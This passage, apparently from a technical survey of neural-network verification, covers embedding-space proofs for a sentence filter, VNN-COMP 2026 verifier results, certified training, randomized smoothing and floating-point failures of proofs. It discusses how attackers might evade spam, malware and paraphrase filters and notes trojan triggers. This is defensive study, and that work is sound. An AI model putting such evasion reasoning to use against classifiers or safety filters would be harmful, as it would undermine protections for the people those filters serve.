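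A counterexample here is a point that may not correspond to any sentence. For example, in two dimensions, the box around variants at (0, 0) and (1, 1) is a square that also contains the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0), where there are no variants. A box with 30 dimensions has over a billion corners, and even hundreds of variants leave almost all of it empty. The 647 violations therefore can't be counted as sentences that fool the filter. To show that a violation matters, someone would have to find a sentence that lands near the counterexample and still has the right meaning.

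The proofs have the opposite limitation, because real paraphrases can fall outside the box. Suppose the makers generated n variants and someone writes another in the same way. In one dimension, the new point lies between the previous lowest and highest values with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). If the dimensions varied independently, the probability for all 30 would be

((n − 1)/(n + 1))³⁰

This is 0.2% for 10 variants and 55% for 100. Real dimensions are probably not independent, which would make these figures too pessimistic. But an attacker would not write the way the generator does, and slang, another language or a question hidden in a longer message may land anywhere.

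Both limitations arise outside the verifiers. The proof covers only the computation after Sentence-BERT, but the attacker controls the text that Sentence-BERT takes as input. One could test the unproven step, from text to embedding, by collecting paraphrases from people who did not make the benchmark and counting how many have embeddings inside the proven boxes.

### Whether a small ball is the wrong property

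Serban and colleagues doubted that tiny changes matter for security. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues made the case more fully in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They looked for realistic situations in which an attacker must start from a given input and may change it only imperceptibly, and found few convincing ones. A spammer, for example, can choose the starting message as well as the changes, because any message that gets past the filter and attracts customers will do.

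A spammer may be able to evade a classifier without modifying an account. Chen and colleagues' ordinary account classifier misses 13.0% of unmodified spam accounts. If its errors were independent, a spammer who set up ten different accounts would have a 75% chance of getting at least one past it. The classifier with all five proven properties misses 18.4%, which raises the chance to 87% under the same assumption. It is therefore more resistant to spammers who modify a detected account, but easier to evade by creating new accounts.

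Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection to proofs in particular in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. They warn that users may take a "guarantee" to cover more than it does. A certificate for an incoming message does not prove that the message was classified correctly, or that nobody altered it before it arrived. Malware misclassified as harmless would still get a strong certificate if it were far from the decision boundary.

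One argument for small-ball properties is that a classifier which fails under tiny changes will also fail when the attacker has more freedom. This is sound for photographs, where almost any small change to the pixels gives another valid photograph. It is weak for programs, because an attacker cannot use most of the points in the ball. A malware classifier could fail at thousands of points near a file without failing on any program that runs.

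A better reply is that the correct label is already known after a small change. Nobody has to relabel a picture of a dog after a change of one brightness level. When the property allows an attacker to rewrite a message, someone has to decide whether each result is still spam, which is hard to express in a formula. Small balls therefore gave researchers a problem on which they could develop solvers and compare them fairly. The work of Chen and colleagues supports this defence, because they applied the same kind of solver to properties much closer to what spammers do.

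For spam and malware, the objection seems right about the property but wrong as an argument against proofs. A certified accuracy for changes of 2/255 is almost useless for judging a malware filter. A proof that no amount of padding lowers the score rules out a method that attackers use, provided that the features respond to padding as the property assumes. Such a proof relies on someone's list of what attackers can do cheaply, and prices change. If followers became as cheap as tweets, the monotonicity proof for follower counts would still be correct, but spammers could get round it cheaply.

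## What verifiers can prove in the annual competition

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the classifier, because a stronger verifier can prove that more of the same network's answers are robust. Since 2020, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year on a shared set of queries. Ladner and colleagues report how 13 tools did on 3,618 queries in the seventh edition, held in July 2026.

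### Queries and points

A query consists of a network, a property file and a time limit. The property file defines a counterexample by giving a range for each input and the outputs that would break the property. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, it lists 3,072 ranges and the condition that some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. The tool must either produce a counterexample or show that none exists. Related queries form a benchmark, and their time limits normally add up to at most six hours. Each team picks one of several rented machines of equal cost, and ten of the 13 tools ran on one with a graphics processor (GPU).

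A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" scores zero. Tools get no extra points for finishing faster within the time limit. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time (150/160). The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. A false proof is not penalised if no tool finds a counterexample.

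These rules let a tool receive credit for properties it has not proven. An entrant called SobolBox samples the inputs, searches for extreme outputs and declares the property proven if they stay within the permitted range. Its developer acknowledges that such answers are not sound. SobolBox still received credit for 204 of them, although they were failed attacks rather than proofs, and it had only two wrong answers.

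The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 and no tool gets less than zero. The main ("regular") track had 24 benchmarks in 2026, so the maximum score was 2,400. Another six benchmarks, which fewer than half of the teams had voted for, formed an "extended" track.

### How α,β-CROWN computes its bounds

α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It uses branch and bound, and its main strength is the way it bounds each case. It begins with a gradient attack, because a counterexample settles the query without any proof. If the attack fails, it carries linear bounds backwards from the margin to the inputs, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2018.

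The α stands for slopes that the program can choose. A neuron that raises the margin needs a straight line below its ReLU, and every line α·z with a slope between 0 and 1 qualifies. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1:

margin = ReLU(x) − 0.5·x + 0.1

The true lowest margin is 0.1, at x = 0. Replacing ReLU(x) with α·x gives

margin ≥ (α − 0.5)·x + 0.1 ≥ 0.1 − |α − 0.5|

This bound is −0.4 with a slope of 0 or 1, which leaves the property undecided, but a slope of 0.5 raises it to 0.1, which proves the property without a split. α,β-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting all of them in the direction that raises the bound fastest. Every slope in the allowed range gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any point without risking a false proof.

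The β takes account of splits. Suppose the program had split the query at x = 0 instead. In the case x ≤ 0 the ReLU outputs 0, so the margin is −0.5·x + 0.1. The fast formula for the minimum still covers the whole range from −1 to 1 and returns −0.4, at x = 1, which lies outside the case. A linear program would respect the condition x ≤ 0 but take much longer. α,β-CROWN adds a term β·x, where β is at least 0:

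−0.5·x + β·x + 0.1

Since x is never positive in this case, the new term can only lower the expression, so the expression's minimum is still a valid lower bound on the margin. With β = 0.5 the minimum is 0.1, which proves that the margin is positive in this case. For x ≥ 0, subtracting β·x has the same effect. β is a Lagrange multiplier. Gradient ascent tunes the multipliers together with the slopes.

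These calculations consist mostly of multiplying large matrices, so a GPU can bound many cases at once. The developers have added other techniques over the years. For smaller networks, the program can pass its tight ranges to the MILP encoding of Tjeng and colleagues. It also adds constraints that link several neurons, some of which it derives from cases it has already closed. Since 2025 it has been able to discard parts of a case that its bounds already prove safe, which the developers say cut the running time by more than half on some control problems.

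### NeuralSAT and learning from conflicts

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, organises its search like a solver for logic puzzles. It treats the state of each undecided neuron as a variable that is true (on) or false (off), and uses bounds to check whether the states fixed so far still allow a counterexample. If they don't, it works out which of them caused the conflict and forbids that combination from then on. Suppose it has fixed six neurons, but the conflict arises only because neuron 3 is on and neuron 8 is off. It then records the rule

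neuron 3 is off or neuron 8 is on

This excludes a quarter of all on/off patterns, including patterns in parts of the search not yet reached. Plain branch and bound closes only the current case and may have to prove the same fact again elsewhere. The two approaches have become more similar, since the constraints that α,β-CROWN derives from closed cases serve a similar purpose.

NeuralSAT needs no tuning, although the rules let every team choose its tool's parameters. It came last of eight tools in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*), second in 2025 and fourth in 2026.

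### The results for 2026

These are the results for the 3,373 queries of the regular track:

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
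| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of these queries and all 245 in the extended track, where it scored the maximum of 600. Vibecheck came second there too, with 574.

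Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months by having Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write the code. The competition found no wrong answers from Vibecheck, which is remarkable for such a program. But a false proof can be exposed only if someone finds a counterexample, whereas the organisers could check Vibecheck's own counterexamples directly. The result is therefore weaker evidence that its 1,947 proofs are correct than that its 1,161 counterexamples are.

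The column of wrong answers includes missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for 963 correct answers on the safeNLP sentence benchmark, but penalties for 86 wrong answers brought its total there down to −3,270, which counted as zero. If all 94 of its wrong answers across all benchmarks had been timeouts, it would have scored about 1,866 overall and finished ahead of PyRAT.

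The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks worth up to 100 points each, for a maximum score of 1,600. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 points, while NeuralSAT scored 1,430.2. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 queries, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample. It won about 98% of the available points in both years, but this share does not measure progress, because the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points however many queries it settles, and the benchmarks change from year to year.

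The ACAS Xu networks show the progress since Reluplex more clearly. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. PyRAT took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 queries on the list, whereas Reluplex needed an average of 11 minutes per network for the third property. Four tools settled all 100 queries that encode 3-SAT puzzles, with up to 100 variables, though logic solvers also solve random puzzles of this size easily.

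α,β-CROWN failed to settle 209 queries correctly, and 199 of them come from just six image-classification benchmarks. It settled nearly all the queries about flight control, power grids, database indexes and the wear of aircraft parts, whose networks mostly have far fewer inputs.

Ladner and colleagues conclude that fast GPU computation of linear bounds, combined with branch and bound, again worked best. For future editions, they want some benchmarks that track progress from year to year, less tuning of tools, and stricter tests of soundness. In the long term, they want to require every tool to back an UNSAT answer with a proof.

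### What the image-classifier queries ask

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on the main image benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Networks | Proven | Counterexample | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | two residual networks, 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | one residual network, 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | two networks, 68,000 and 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
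| VGG-16 | one network, 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | three networks, 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Certified training | six convolutional networks | 27 | 11 | 22 |

A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output. The two residual networks for CIFAR-100 have 17 and 19 convolutional layers, and the larger is almost identical to ResNet-18, a common design. A verifier has 100 seconds for each image.

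The largest network, VGG-16, has the best results, and the smallest networks have some of the worst. VGG-16 classifies ImageNet photographs, each given as 150,528 numbers, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its queries. Some queries allow changes to every number, but others allow a change to only one, which leaves few neurons to split. The time limits also average 20 minutes. The program can therefore process a network of this size, but the 18 proofs don't establish that VGG-16 withstands an ordinary L∞ attack.

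A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others. This involves multiplying computed values together, and the products are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The networks in the benchmark have only two or three layers and label about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Even with a budget of 1/255, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 queries unresolved.

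One tool, ACT, got credit for proving all 200 queries on the transformer benchmark. The report does not explain this result, which is surprising because ACT proved only 35 queries on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. No tool found a counterexample on the transformer benchmark, so a program that always answered "proven" would have got the same score. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may fail to reveal unsound verifiers, and Brix and colleagues note that the 2024 version of the verifier Marabou was unsound on it because its optimiser could miss counterexamples. ACT's proofs may be genuine, but someone should check them before anyone cites them as progress. They did not affect who won, but they account for 38.5 of the 56 points α,β-CROWN lost.

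The traffic-sign networks round most of their weights to +1 or −1 to save memory. No tool proved any of the benchmark's 45 queries, which cover nine images at budgets of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. Many of these budgets are large enough for counterexamples to exist.

### How the choice of queries affects the solved share

The CIFAR-100 benchmark uses a filtered set of test images, so settling 80% of its queries does not mean settling 80% of the test images. The proposers removed the images for which basic linear bounds give a proof. They kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the benchmark, to catch unsound tools. For the vision transformers, they removed the images that were easy to prove robust, then used a PGD attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts to find and remove nearly all the images with adversarial examples. This left mostly images that are hard to prove robust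 and hard to attack.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, runs PGD and then computes linear bounds with optimised slopes, but it never splits a query into cases. It proved nothing on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, as expected after such filtering. On the malware benchmark MalBeWare it settled 149 of the 150 queries, so that benchmark hardly tests branch and bound.

The certified-training benchmark allows a comparison between a verifier's results on a full test set and on a filtered sample. Its proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it settled 95% of these 60,000 queries. He then picked ten queries per network: two that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took longer and three that timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 63% of the selected queries, with about six minutes for each.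 The selection also put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, because it had already timed out on 18 of the 60 queries.

The choice of benchmarks may also favour α,β-CROWN, because its developers proposed seven of the 24 regular ones, one of them with outside partners, and know these networks well. On one of the seven, about keeping a small drone stable, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any queries. The ranking is good evidence about which tools are strong, but the share of queries a verifier solves is not a reliable guide to how many of a classifier's answers it can prove.

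### Training networks for the verifier

How much a verifier can prove depends heavily on how the network was trained. Adversarial training computes the loss at the worst image an attack finds, which can underestimate the worst-case loss. Interval bound propagation, the method of Gowal and colleagues, uses interval bounds on the margin to compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For the two-neuron classifier with c = 2.5, the attack reached a margin of 0.5 and the interval bound was −1.5. With the usual two-class loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), adversarial training would use a loss of 0.47 and interval training would use 1.70.

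Interval training changes the weights until even the loose interval bound is positive. This makes the network easy to verify but less accurate, because the training also penalises violations that cannot occur. Training with tighter bounds has usually worked less well, which De Palma attributes to interval bounds responding more smoothly to changes in the weights.

Newer methods mix the optimistic and the pessimistic calculation and leave the remaining work to branch and bound. A method called CC-IBP mixes the margins, using a weight w between 0 and 1:

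mixed margin = (1 − w)·(margin under attack) + w·(interval bound)

With w = 0.1, the example gives 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.3. MTL-IBP mixes the two losses instead. SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box that contains the attacked image, so the ranges stay narrower.

De Palma improves on these methods with a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. The new network is trained with the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for differences between the values in its last hidden layer and the teacher's. These networks did better than those trained without a teacher, which suggests that the teacher's features are useful even though verifiers cannot prove its robustness. A teacher with ordinary training gave worse results.

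### Certified and attack-tested accuracy on CIFAR-10

The following table lists both kinds of accuracy in percent. The first three rows for each budget come from De Palma, and the MTL-IBP rows describe two of the competition's certified-training networks. The certified figures for adversarial training cover only the first 500 test images.

| Budget | Training | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
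|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | adversarial | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83 | 69.03 | 63.51 |
| 2/255 | CC-IBP with teacher | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 83.54 | – | 66.04 |
| 8/255 | adversarial | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13 | 36.06 | 34.89 |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP with teacher | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 57.19 | – | 35.49 |

For the networks trained with a teacher, the gap between the last two columns is 6.2 points at 2/255 and 1.35 points at 8/255. This gap is the share of images that remain undecided because AutoAttack found no adversarial example and the verifier found no proof.

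Most of the undecided images are probably robust. On the MTL-IBP networks, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.58% of the images at 2/255 and 1.34% at 8/255, which is close to the two gaps. If the verifier often found adversarial examples that attacks miss, the gaps should be clearly larger than the share of timeouts. This comparison is rough because the networks are different. SuperSimple's plain PGD attack also found 11 counterexamples on the certified-training benchmark and 33 on CIFAR-100, the same numbers as α,β-CROWN. But some of the undecided images may have adversarial examples that neither program can find, and the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues found many on handwritten digits that PGD had missed.

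Timeouts can also make the more robust of two networks look worse. The competition's benchmark includes a wider version of the MTL-IBP network for 2/255. Its certified accuracy is 60.28%, compared with 66.04% for the narrower one, but the verifier timed out on 14.33% of the images for the wide network and 6.58% for the narrow one. If every undecided image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the narrow one 72.62%, so we can't tell from these figures which is more robust.

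At 8/255, the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard reaches 73.71% under AutoAttack, 38.7 points above the certified 35.05%. Failed proofs account for only 1.35 points of this gap. Another 5.2 points are the difference under AutoAttack between De Palma's adversarially trained network and the ones he trained for verification. The remaining 32.1 points separate his adversarially trained network from the leaderboard's model, which is far larger and had more training data. A faster verifier would therefore do little for the networks in the table at this perturbation size. To close more of the gap, a verifier would have to handle much larger networks, or networks that weren't trained for verification.

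De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255, where his teacher network improved accuracy on unaltered images but hardly changed certified accuracy. He notes that 1-Lipschitz networks do better there. Their design prevents the output from changing by more than the input does, so a large enough margin proves robustness.

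## ImageNet classifiers and guarantees obtained by sampling

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks that classify it well are much larger than those for which verifiers can prove robustness on most images. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) first changes the classifier, then uses random tests to obtain a guarantee for networks of this size. Lecuyer and co-workers had already proposed this method, called randomized smoothing, but with a weaker guarantee.

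The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input and adds Gaussian noise to each, which means a separate random number with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. It runs the original network, called the base classifier, on all the copies and answers with the most common class. Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the winning class. If p is above one half, the vote cannot change within this Euclidean distance:

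radius = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. The formula holds for a base classifier of any size and design.

### Why the vote cannot change nearby

Suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance d. The noisy copies then form the same cloud as before, shifted by d. To find the fewest votes the winning class could have left, imagine an opponent who designs the base classifier and must only give that class a share p of the original cloud. The opponent does most damage by giving other classes the points that are rare in the original cloud but common in the shifted one, and these lie furthest in the direction of the attack. The worst base classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack,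 at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. The winning class keeps this share of the shifted cloud:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This lower bound is more than one half whenever d is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p). In the example, the class keeps at least 63% of the votes under an attack of length 1.0, but could keep only 47% under one of length 1.2.

Knowing only p is not enough to guarantee a larger radius, because the base classifier might have that flat boundary. The base classifier may also have adversarial examples well inside the radius, but they don't affect the vote as long as they are rare among the noisy copies.

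### How sampling caps the radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, report the class and the radius for that bound. Otherwise abstain.

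Step 2 needs new copies because the first 100 were used to pick the winner, and reusing them would exaggerate its share. For the same share of votes, more copies give a larger radius. With σ = 0.5, a class that wins 99 of 100 votes gets a radius of 0.67, and one that wins 99,000 of 100,000 gets 1.15.

Even a unanimous vote does not prove that p is 1. If all n copies agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/n), since a class with a smaller p would win every vote less than 0.1% of the time. This caps the radius:

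| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Largest radius | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Cohen and colleagues say 4σ requires about 100,000 copies, but their formula gives about 218,000. More noise raises the cap, but it also hides the object in the picture and makes the base classifier less accurate.

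### ImageNet results from 2019 to 2025

An ordinary network does badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) avoided this training by putting a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, in front of an existing classifier. The guarantee still holds because the two networks together count as one base classifier.

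The denoiser makes mistakes, however. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write its output as

original image + σ·(true noise − estimated noise)

They trained the classifier on noise that a gradient step had altered to make these errors as harmful as possible. This is adversarial training applied to the noise. The table compares their ImageNet results with those of 2019, in percent:

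| Radius | 2019, certified | 2019, unaltered images | 2025, certified | 2025, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 | 74 | 79 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 | 64 | 79 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 | 40 | 68 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 | 29 | 68 |

(The 57% in the third row is probably a mistake. Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.5 for that row, which caps the radius at 1.91, so the result must come from a noisier model. Their model with σ = 1.0 labels 44% of unaltered images correctly.)

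The figures for 2025 are the highest in recent papers that report ImageNet results at these radii, but they don't show which method is best. They cover only 100 images, so the 74% could easily fall between 64% and 82% on the full test set. Hedayatnia and colleagues compare their ImageNet results only with two versions of the 2022 method. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) also claims state-of-the-art results, with much less computation.

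The samples of images are small because certification takes a lot of computation. Hedayatnia and colleagues classify 10,100 noisy copies of each image, and each copy passes through a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million. In 2019, one image took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 50,000 images take more than 1,500 hours at that speed.

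Park and colleagues replace the sampling with a surrogate that predicts the vote shares in one run. They measure how far the surrogate tends to overestimate the winning share on separate calibration images, and subtract a safety offset from every prediction. Certified accuracy stays within 0.84 points of that of sampling with a fixed number of copies, and after about 100,000 images the surrogate has saved as much computation as its training used. But the confidence level now applies only to images drawn at random from the same source as the calibration images, so an attacker can look for an image on which the surrogate overestimates the winning share by more than the offset.

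Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report using almost ten times less computation. They approximate the network by a linear function around the image and sample from a distribution fitted to that approximation. Their certificates therefore depend on how good the approximation is, and their accuracies are not directly comparable with those in the table.

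### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the vote, so a company that certifies the smoothed classifier but runs the base classifier alone has no guarantee. Answering by vote takes less computation than certifying because it needs fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can make it abstain more often by moving an image to a point where two classes are almost tied, even inside the certified radius.

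The 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately. Among 50,000 certified images, up to 50 radii could therefore be expected to be too large, whereas a sound verifier's proofs have no such error rate.

The radius is a Euclidean distance, which limits what it can guarantee under an L∞ budget. If each of the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet photograph changes by ε, the Euclidean length of the change is about 388·ε. A radius of 1.0 therefore covers an L∞ budget of only 0.66 brightness levels out of 255, less than the smallest change to a digital image. Covering 8/255 requires a radius of 12.2. Even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

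Smaller images lose less in this conversion. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 covers an L∞ budget of 2/255, and Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of 500 test images at that radius, close to the share that verifiers prove robust for networks trained for verification. Larger images can tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out in response to the concern about image size, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of it. However, the noise levels used on ImageNet are still far too low for a budget of 8/255.

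### Estimating the share of inputs that break a property

Sampling can also estimate how many permitted inputs violate a property of an unchanged classifier. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) choose a probability distribution over the permitted inputs, such as a uniform one over all inputs within ε, and estimate the probability of a violation. They argue that this is more informative than a solver's yes-or-no answer, because a network with one counterexample in a billion inputs differs greatly from a network with one in ten.

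Webb and colleagues checked 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of these, 172 had counterexamples, and ten billion random tests per property missed the counterexamples to eight of them. A method called multi-level splitting found counterexamples to all 172, typically in about three seconds instead of three minutes:

1. Draw 10,000 random permitted inputs and compute their margins.
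2. Keep the 10% with the lowest margins, and note the highest margin among them as the new level.
3. Copy the inputs that are left until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy at random many times, but reject any move that takes its margin above the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares from all the rounds.

For the two-neuron classifier with c = 1.99, the first level is a margin of about 0.36 and the second is about 0.03. A quarter of the inputs below the second level violate the property, so the estimated share of violating inputs is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.25%, which is correct.

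If there are no violations, the level never reaches zero, so the program stops when its estimate of the probability of a violation falls below a chosen threshold, and reports zero. In one set of handwritten-digit experiments, the threshold was e^(−250), or about 10^(−109).

### Counting with a solver

Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, count violations with logic instead. They use networks whose weights are all +1 or −1 and images whose pixels are black or white, so a logical formula can describe the whole computation. Adding random conditions to the formula divides its solutions into small groups of roughly equal size. A solver lists every solution in one group, and the program multiplies that count by the number of groups. With 40 solutions in one of 2²⁰ groups, the estimate is about 42 million.

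In the standard setting, the counter's estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80% confidence. Unlike random sampling, the counter did not need noticeably more time when violations were rarer. It finished 97.1% of 1,056 counts within 24 hours each, on networks with up to 51,410 parameters.

For digits of 10 by 10 pixels, Baluta and colleagues counted how many images with a few flipped pixels got a different class. The shares for their least and most accurate networks were as follows:

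| Accuracy on test images | Up to 2 pixels flipped | 5 pixels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 11.10% | 22.27% |
| 88% | 13.15% | 38.70% |

The more accurate network has more adversarial examples here, though 17 of its 30 counts for five pixels timed out. A counter is hardly necessary for the first column, because a tester could try all 5,051 ways to flip at most two of 100 pixels. Counters are more useful for trojans, where up to 2⁹⁶ images contain a given trigger. Baluta and colleagues found that a trigger's success on test images can differ significantly from its success on all images that contain it. However, almost all of those images are random dots, and an attacker cares about the ones that look like digits.

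In *QuantifyML*, Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2021) translate a trained model into a C program and then into a formula whose solutions a model counter can count. They trained a small network on the outputs of an ACAS Xu network and checked it against the original properties. The small network satisfied property 2 on all 228 test inputs to which the property applied, but the count showed that it violated the property on about 26% of all the inputs the property covers. The test set had no inputs to which property 5 applied, and the count showed that the network violated that property on every input it covers.

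They also counted a decision tree's correct answers around ten handwritten digits, for changes of one brightness level. Around a five, a seven and an eight, 10,000 random tests found no errors, but by the counts only 99.99% of answers were correct. These counts need checking, because the count around a four was also 99.99%, yet only 63.58% of 10,000 random tests were correct. That difference is practically impossible if both cover the same images with equal weight. The counting method could not handle any neural network for images, even after they held 10% of the pixels constant.

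### Reliability and security

*Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020), a survey of solution counting, remarks that a few counterexamples seem acceptable for neural networks. This is reasonable for a reliability engineer, who can compare the resulting failure rate with other risks, such as a broken sensor. For example, if one in a billion permitted inputs causes an error, a system that receives a million random permitted inputs a day fails about once every 1,000 days.

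A security property, however, must hold for every permitted input, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs has a margin that falls in proportion to the sum of the changes to all 3,072 pixel values, and becomes negative once that sum reaches half of its maximum. Random changes mostly cancel out, so fewer than one in 10¹⁶⁶ permitted images violates the property. With the threshold of 10⁻¹⁰⁹, the method of Webb and colleagues would report a violation probability of zero. An attacker can still find a violation in a single step by using the gradient, which shows that raising every value by ε lowers the margin fastest.

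Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are when there is an effective adversary. A large share of counterexamples is still a security problem, because an attacker needs no skill to find one. If 11% of the images with up to two flipped pixels fool a network, an attacker who picks among those images at random needs about nine tries on average. A small share is not comparably reassuring, because a skilled attacker may still find the rare counterexamples.

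Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, but it avoids this mistake because its noise is much larger than the changes it guards against and it converts the vote among noisy copies into a distance. In the example with ε = 8/255, the boundary is 0.87 from the photograph in Euclidean distance. With σ = 0.25, about 25 of 100,000 noisy copies would cross it, so the certified radius would almost certainly be below 0.87. Smoothing would therefore not certify the photograph for the full L∞ budget, which requires a radius of 1.74.

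## When a proven property fails on the deployed machine

Unlike a guarantee obtained by sampling, a verifier's proof is certain, but it usually applies only to a network that computes with exact real numbers. Deployed networks round the result of nearly every operation. If the lowest margin in the permitted region is close enough to zero, rounding can make it negative, and the proven property is then false for the deployed program.

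### Why the order of addition matters

Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If one adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Many networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. In that arithmetic,

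(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

because 16,777,217 needs 25 binary digits.

A neuron may have thousands of products to add up, and the software adds them in whatever order is fastest. *TAO* (2025) gives three reasons why deployed networks do not always reproduce the same output: the order of summation, the merging of several steps into one, and the scheduling of parallel work.

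Rounding can also invalidate a mathematical property that a proof relies on. The function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes decreases. On the three-digit calculator, the denominator for 0.494 rounds to 1.49 and the result is 0.332, but for the larger input 0.496 the denominator rounds to 1.50 and the result falls to 0.331.

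### Images that a verifier wrongly certified

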